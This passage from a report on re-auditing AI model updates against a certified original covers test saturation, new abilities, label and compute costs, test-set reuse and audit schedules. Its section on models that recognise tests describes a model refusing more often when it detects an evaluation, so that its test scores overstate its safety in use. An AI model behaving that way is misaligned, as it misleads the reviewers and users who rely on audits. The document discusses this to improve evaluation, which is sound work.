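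Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports an older model's results on a new test. The test is a set of extended conversations about election integrity, in which Claude Opus 4.8 produced more failed and borderline responses than Opus 5. In June, Anthropic updated its extended safety conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new kinds of misuse, and compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer could likewise give a new test to a certified original of any age, as long as it still runs.

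When a test changes, the reviewer can run the original and the current version on both the old and the new test. Suppose the current version is 0.2 points worse than the original on the old test and 3 points worse on the new one. The old test was probably missing part of the decline, which gives the reviewer reason to doubt the approvals that relied on it. The reviewer would not discover this by running only the current version on the new test.

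Outsiders often can't make this comparison because developers drop old tests or leave out the details. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer give scores for MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The reason may be saturation, but a developer could also omit a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

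Missing details make it hard to rerun a test on an older model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores, and that some experts wondered whether the company had rerun tests under different conditions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that Astra's system card did not give the number of items in an internal test of false claims.

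Saturation causes a different problem on tests where a high score indicates danger. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The model's score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people. Running an older model would show whether the ability had grown, but not how dangerous it had become. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi similarly complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

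### Abilities the first audit never covered

The original is a poor baseline on some tests. Suppose that the certified model could not operate a computer, and that later versions can. On a test of harmful computer tasks, the original gets a perfect score only because it can't complete any computer task. A later model that refuses 97% of the tasks and carries out the rest will look worse, even though its judgement about what to refuse may be better.

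A reviewer can partly solve this by measuring ability and willingness separately. In its test of influence campaigns, Anthropic ran a version of Opus 5 without safeguards to see what the model could do, and the finished model to see whether it would refuse. The version without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself, and the finished model continued to refuse. If a later version became more capable but refused just as reliably, a reviewer could tell from the two results that only its ability had changed.

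To assess a new ability, the reviewer needs either an absolute standard or a new full audit, with the model audited then serving as the reference for that ability alone. A model might then have one reference for refusing harmful requests in conversation and a later one for operating a computer. The certificate would have to state which abilities each audit covered, since users might otherwise assume that the original approval covered them all.

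Finding a new test that works for very different models can also be difficult. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried ways of telling models apart when ordinary accuracy scores no longer could. It found signs that these methods can fail when new models take a fundamentally different approach. Such a change is most likely when the original is several generations old.

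### Models that recognise tests

A newer model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. According to an outside analysis by Failure-First, Anthropic found signs of such recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, but not in its answers, in 7.6% of audit turns. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

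Running the original on the same test doesn't correct for the current model's ability to recognise test prompts. Suppose the original answers 5% of harmful requests both in tests and in use. The current model answers 8% in use, but it recognises half of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of those, so it answers 4% in the test. The reviewer sees a small improvement, although the model has become substantially worse in use.

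Comparing both models on recorded requests from real users, as Usama and Qadir propose for leakage, would make the test harder to recognise. But most users never make a harmful request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would have to run both models on about a million requests to compare them on 1,000 harmful ones. The reviewer could instead search the records for suspicious requests first, but might miss the well-disguised ones.

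## What re-auditing against the original costs

Comparing a candidate with the certified original takes less work than repeating the full audit. For a comparison, the reviewer runs both versions on existing tests and checks whether the candidate does worse. In a full audit, experts also search for problems that nobody has written a test for.

| Cost | Comparison with the original | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
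| Old weights | Storage, and computers to run them during each comparison | None, unless the auditor also compares versions |
| Computing | Two versions on the same tests | One version on many more tests |
| Human labels | Only where the two versions differ | Every answer that a program can't grade |
| Expert testing | Little, unless the comparison fails | Specialists look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards |
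| Fresh test data | New examples of familiar tasks | Also new kinds of test for new abilities |
| Delay | Can run while a few people try the update | Usually has to finish before release |

Storing the original model is the smallest expense. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs roughly $40–50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model costs more, but the reviewer needs to run it only during a comparison.

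### Published prices of evaluations

Most published prices cover only the computing for automated tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the project cost about $40,000, with only one run for each combination of model and agent software. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on a selection of these benchmarks at about $800 in fees to model providers.

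Testing the most capable models can cost far more. One run on GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost up to $2,829. The leaderboard's researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, costs several hundred dollars, and that a pass through a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. A developer may need dozens of such runs while building one product.

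Testing an old original alongside the candidate may add little to the cost of an audit. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on natural hazards, cost $2,502 to run in full with GPT-5.6 Sol and $516 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If GPT-4o were the certified original and GPT-5.6 Sol the candidate, running both would cost about a fifth more than running the candidate alone. These are list prices, so a developer using its own computers would pay a different amount.

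A tighter tolerance makes the audit much more expensive, however. Suppose that two versions of an agent get different results on 20% of tasks and that the candidate is as good as the original. To have an 80% chance of confirming at 95% confidence that the candidate is within tolerance, the reviewer needs about 500 tasks if the tolerance is 5 points and about 12,400 if it is 1 point. At $3.26 per task, the median that Ndzomga reports for SWE-bench Verified, running both versions would cost about $3,200 for the 5-point tolerance and $81,000 for the 1-point tolerance. The version of that benchmark on the leaderboard has only 50 tasks, so one task changes the score by 2 points.

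Ndzomga suggests saving money by testing agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. But the reduced test is much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark, especially if the agent uses unfamiliar software. A correct ranking isn't enough for a reviewer checking a tolerance, who needs to know the size of a loss. The method also needs tasks of medium difficulty, which are rare in a safety test where almost every model refuses almost every request. Ndzomga recommends keeping the full benchmark for the first evaluation, for monitoring drift and for major changes in ability.

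*EarlyEval* instead stops an agent partway through a task once a program can predict whether the agent will succeed. On three benchmarks, this used far fewer steps while largely preserving the agents' scores and ranking. Stopping early could be risky in a safety audit, because an agent may cause harm in the skipped steps.

### Labels for ten updates

When people have to judge the answers, their time can cost more than the computing. Under the law in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, comparing two versions takes on the order of ρ²/ε² labels, where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε the tolerance. The totals below apply this law to a series of ten updates, which Balachandran did not do.

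Suppose each version disagrees with the one before it on a share d of inputs. Version k then disagrees with the original on at most a share k × d of inputs, the sum of the disagreements between successive versions. Let one unit of work be d²/ε², the amount needed to check one update against the version it replaces. Checking version k against the original takes at most k² units.

In the table's example, d is 5% and ε is 1 point. Each check has 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing a candidate as good as its baseline, which makes one unit about 155 labels. The hours assume five seconds per label. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) consider that rate possible with a well-designed labelling tool.

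| Checks | Limit on total loss | Units | Labels in the example | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten against the incumbent, tolerance ε | 10ε | 10 | 1,550 | 2 |
| All ten against the incumbent, tolerance ε/10 | ε | 1,000 | 155,000 | 215 |
| Only the tenth, against the original | ε, at the tenth version | At most 100 | At most 15,500 | 22 |
| All ten against the original | ε, at every version | At most 385 | At most 60,000 | 83 |

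The first row needs few units because it allows ten times the loss. Dividing the tolerance by ten lowers the limit to ε but multiplies the units needed for every check by 100. Comparing all ten versions with the original gives the same guarantee with at most 385 units (1 + 4 + 9 + ... + 100), because disagreement reaches ten times d only at the last update.

Checking only the tenth version takes even fewer units, but an earlier version may have lost more than ε while people were using it. If the tenth version fails, the reviewer also has to find an earlier one that the developer can restore. Checking the fifth would take at most another 25 units.

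The number of hours depends heavily on who judges the answers. If a specialist needs five minutes to check each medical answer, comparing the tenth version with the original could take about 1,300 hours.

### When the totals change

The totals leave out logarithmic factors, such as the extra labels needed to keep the chance of error low over a whole series of checks. They also apply only when every candidate is as good as its baseline. If a version is actually worse than its baseline by half the tolerance, the reviewer needs about four times as many labels to pass it.

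The square law applies when the disagreement rate is at least about twice the tolerance, as it is in every check in the example. If disagreement is below half the tolerance, the reviewer needs no labels. For low disagreement rates above half the tolerance, Balachandran found that the number of labels rose in proportion to ρ, and tightening the tolerance from 2 points to 1 raised the median from 600 to 1,015 instead of quadrupling it. If the number of labels were proportional to ρ/ε throughout, the four totals would be 10, 100, 10 and 55, and the strict incremental checks would still need the most labels.

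Disagreement with the original may also grow more slowly than assumed in the table, because later updates can change the same answers again or change them back. The table below shows the effect on the two schemes that use the original.

| Disagreement with the original after k updates | Only the tenth version | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| k × d | 100 units | 385 units |
| √k × d | 10 units | 55 units |
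| d | 1 unit | 10 units |

The middle row could apply if successive updates moved the model's preferences in unrelated directions. In the last row, the updates keep changing the same small set of answers.

Usama and Qadir offer some evidence of slower growth. After four anchored updates, their models had drifted about a third as far from the original as the sum of the certified limits allowed. If disagreement after ten updates were also a third of the sum, checking the tenth version would take about 11 units instead of 100. The reduction might be smaller, since the certified limits include margins of error as well as actual changes.

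Before anyone judges answers, a reviewer can run the original and current versions on unlabelled inputs to measure how often they disagree and estimate how many labels the audit will need.

The comparison also changes if a program grades the results, as in many software tasks. The amount of computing then depends on the number of test cases needed, which is proportional to ρ/ε². If disagreement grows as fast as possible, the four schemes in the first table would take 10, 1,000, 10 and 55 units of computing, where one unit is again a check against the incumbent. A single comparison between the tenth version and the original would use no more computing than ten incremental checks.

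### How repeated use wears out a test set

The totals are based on new labels for every check. On a task with fixed right answers, a reviewer could save money by labelling one large set of questions and reusing it for every version. But the developer would learn something about those questions from each verdict.

A candidate can pass partly because it happens to do well on the questions in the set. If the developer builds the next version from it and again keeps whatever passes, the model gradually adapts to the test, even if the developer never sees a question. Each result then makes the model look better than it is.

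In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case. They started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it. A developer then proposed 50 changes, all tested on the same 100 cases. The developer saw only whether each change passed, and kept changing the model in any direction that had passed before. A reviewer who treated every test as if it were the first had a 75% chance of approving at least one worse version.

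The simulation measured quality by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. By the end, the tests showed a gain of at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Every test compared the candidate with the original model, so using a fixed reference does not prevent misleading results when the test set has been reused too many times.

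Dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of checks may not be enough when audits reuse inputs. Balachandran writes that audits can share traffic and keep their guarantee because their chances of error add up. But each audit's chance of error is valid only if the candidate doesn't depend on the inputs used to test it, so Usama and Qadir require a stricter correction for reused inputs.

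### Fresh, shared and sealed test sets

Renggli and colleagues built ease.ml/ci, a system that automatically tests each new version of a model and calculates how many labelled examples the tests require. The company developing the model sets the margin of error, the reliability and the number of versions it expects to test. After testing that many versions, the system alerts the company that it needs a new test set, and the developers can use the old one to improve their model.

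The table shows how many labels are needed to measure the accuracy of 32 versions to within 1 point, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of the measurements is off by more than that. Renggli and colleagues chose 32 because it is about a month of daily updates. Measuring a single version to the same standard takes about 46,000 labels.

| Test data | What the developer learns | Labels for 32 versions |
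|---|---|---|
| A fresh set for each version | Every verdict | About 2 million |
| One set with a shared error budget | Every verdict | About 157,000 |
| One sealed set | Nothing | About 63,000 |

A fresh set avoids the problem of reuse and reflects how people currently use the model. It costs the most if someone has to label everything from scratch, but in some settings the right answers get recorded anyway. Feng has the manufacturer lock each proposed version of a medical algorithm before the next batch of monitoring data comes in. If doctors record each patient's outcome as part of ordinary care, labeling that batch may cost little extra.

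With a shared error budget, the reviewer reuses one set but demands stronger evidence from each test. After 32 pass-or-fail verdicts, there are 2³², or about 4 billion, possible histories. The budget has to cover all of them, but the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of that figure. If the developer learned exact scores, there would be many more possible histories, so the calculation works only if the reviewer reveals nothing beyond the verdict.

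The reviewer can also divide the permitted error more efficiently. When a candidate passes, Feng and Pennello's team transfer its share to later tests. In one of their methods, the developer also describes a series of updates in advance, and the closer the real updates stay to that plan, the less the reviewer has to correct for reusing the test data. In a simulation with 15 possible tests on 800 cases, dividing the permitted error equally among all histories produced an average of two approvals. An existing method of transferring the error produced 4.5, and the team's two new methods produced 5 and 5.5. With the best of them, the final model's average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.80.

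A sealed set needs the fewest labels because the developer can't adapt to results that stay secret. In ease.ml/ci, the system accepts every version and emails the verdict to someone outside the development team. A reviewer who has to approve or reject each update can't keep the verdict secret, because the decision reveals it.

A compromise in ease.ml/ci suits occasional comparisons with the original. The developer learns each verdict, but the reviewer replaces the test set as soon as the verdict changes. Until then, every verdict has been the same, so there are only 32 possible histories to allow for, and the reviewer needs the same number of labels as for a sealed set. If most versions pass the comparison with the original, one set can last a long time. The reviewer must also run the tests where the developer can't record the questions, or the set won't stay secret.

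These figures are for measuring one model's accuracy. Measuring the difference in accuracy between two models to within a percentage point takes more labels, about 640,000 for 32 versions if the developer learns every verdict. If the two models disagree on less than 10% of inputs, the number falls to about 67,000. Labelling only the disagreements reduces the work to 2,188 labels per version, or about three hours a day for a team that releases daily. The saving shrinks as more of the model's answers differ from the original's.

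### A schedule based on accumulated change

A reviewer can use cheap checks to decide when the more expensive ones are necessary:

1. At every update, compare the candidate with the incumbent. Add the largest loss consistent with the result to a running total.
2. If one more update could take the total over the limit, compare the next candidate directly with the original. If it passes, restart the total from the largest loss consistent with that comparison.
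3. Do a full audit if the comparison with the original fails and the developer still wants to release the candidate, or if the tests no longer cover what the model can do.

Suppose the limit on total loss is 3 points and the tolerance for each update is 1 point. Over four updates, the upper ends of the confidence intervals are 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the running total is 2.6. A fifth update could bring the total to 3.6, so the reviewer compares the fifth candidate with the original. If the upper end of the interval for the loss relative to the original is 1.2 points, the candidate passes and the total restarts at 1.2. The reviewer has to divide the permitted chance of error among all these intervals, or the total won't have the stated confidence.

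If the reviewer compares only the fifth and tenth versions with the original, the ten incremental checks and two direct comparisons take at most 135 units, with a tolerance of ε for each check. Comparing all ten versions with the original takes up to 385. With only two direct comparisons, the versions in between may lose more than ε, though the running total still limits how much. If the tenth version fails, the developer can restore the fifth without another test, provided the fifth still works with the current tools.

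The same schedule works for changed behaviour if the reviewer adds up disagreement rates instead of losses. No one has to label anything until the sum nears the limit. Even then, the reviewer can often postpone labelling further by measuring disagreement with the original directly.

A failed comparison doesn't always require a full audit. The developer can withdraw the candidate, repair it and resubmit it with new test data. A full audit makes sense if the developer believes the measured loss is acceptable, perhaps because the update makes the model much better at something else. New abilities require a full audit even if the model passes every comparison, because tests written for a chatbot won't show how the model behaves once it can send emails or make payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes "continuous, risk-responsive assurance" for outside audits of AI companies.

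The schedule should also set a maximum time between full audits, because the running total leaves out changes that nobody submitted for review.

### Daily releases

A developer who releases updates every day can't rely on the sum of the daily disagreement rates. At the noise levels that Usama and Qadir measured for multiple-choice answers (0.4–1.2%), that sum would exceed a 3% limit within three to eight days even if the updates changed nothing.

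Comparing with the original once a week would be better, because the noise then enters only once. The daily check against the incumbent can be smaller and used mainly to catch sudden failures. The weekly comparison can run in the background without delaying updates. If the model fails it, the developer has at most a week of updates to undo, but users may already have had the worse version for several days. For a model that recommends drug doses, the reviewer might reasonably require the comparison with the original before every release and accept the delay.
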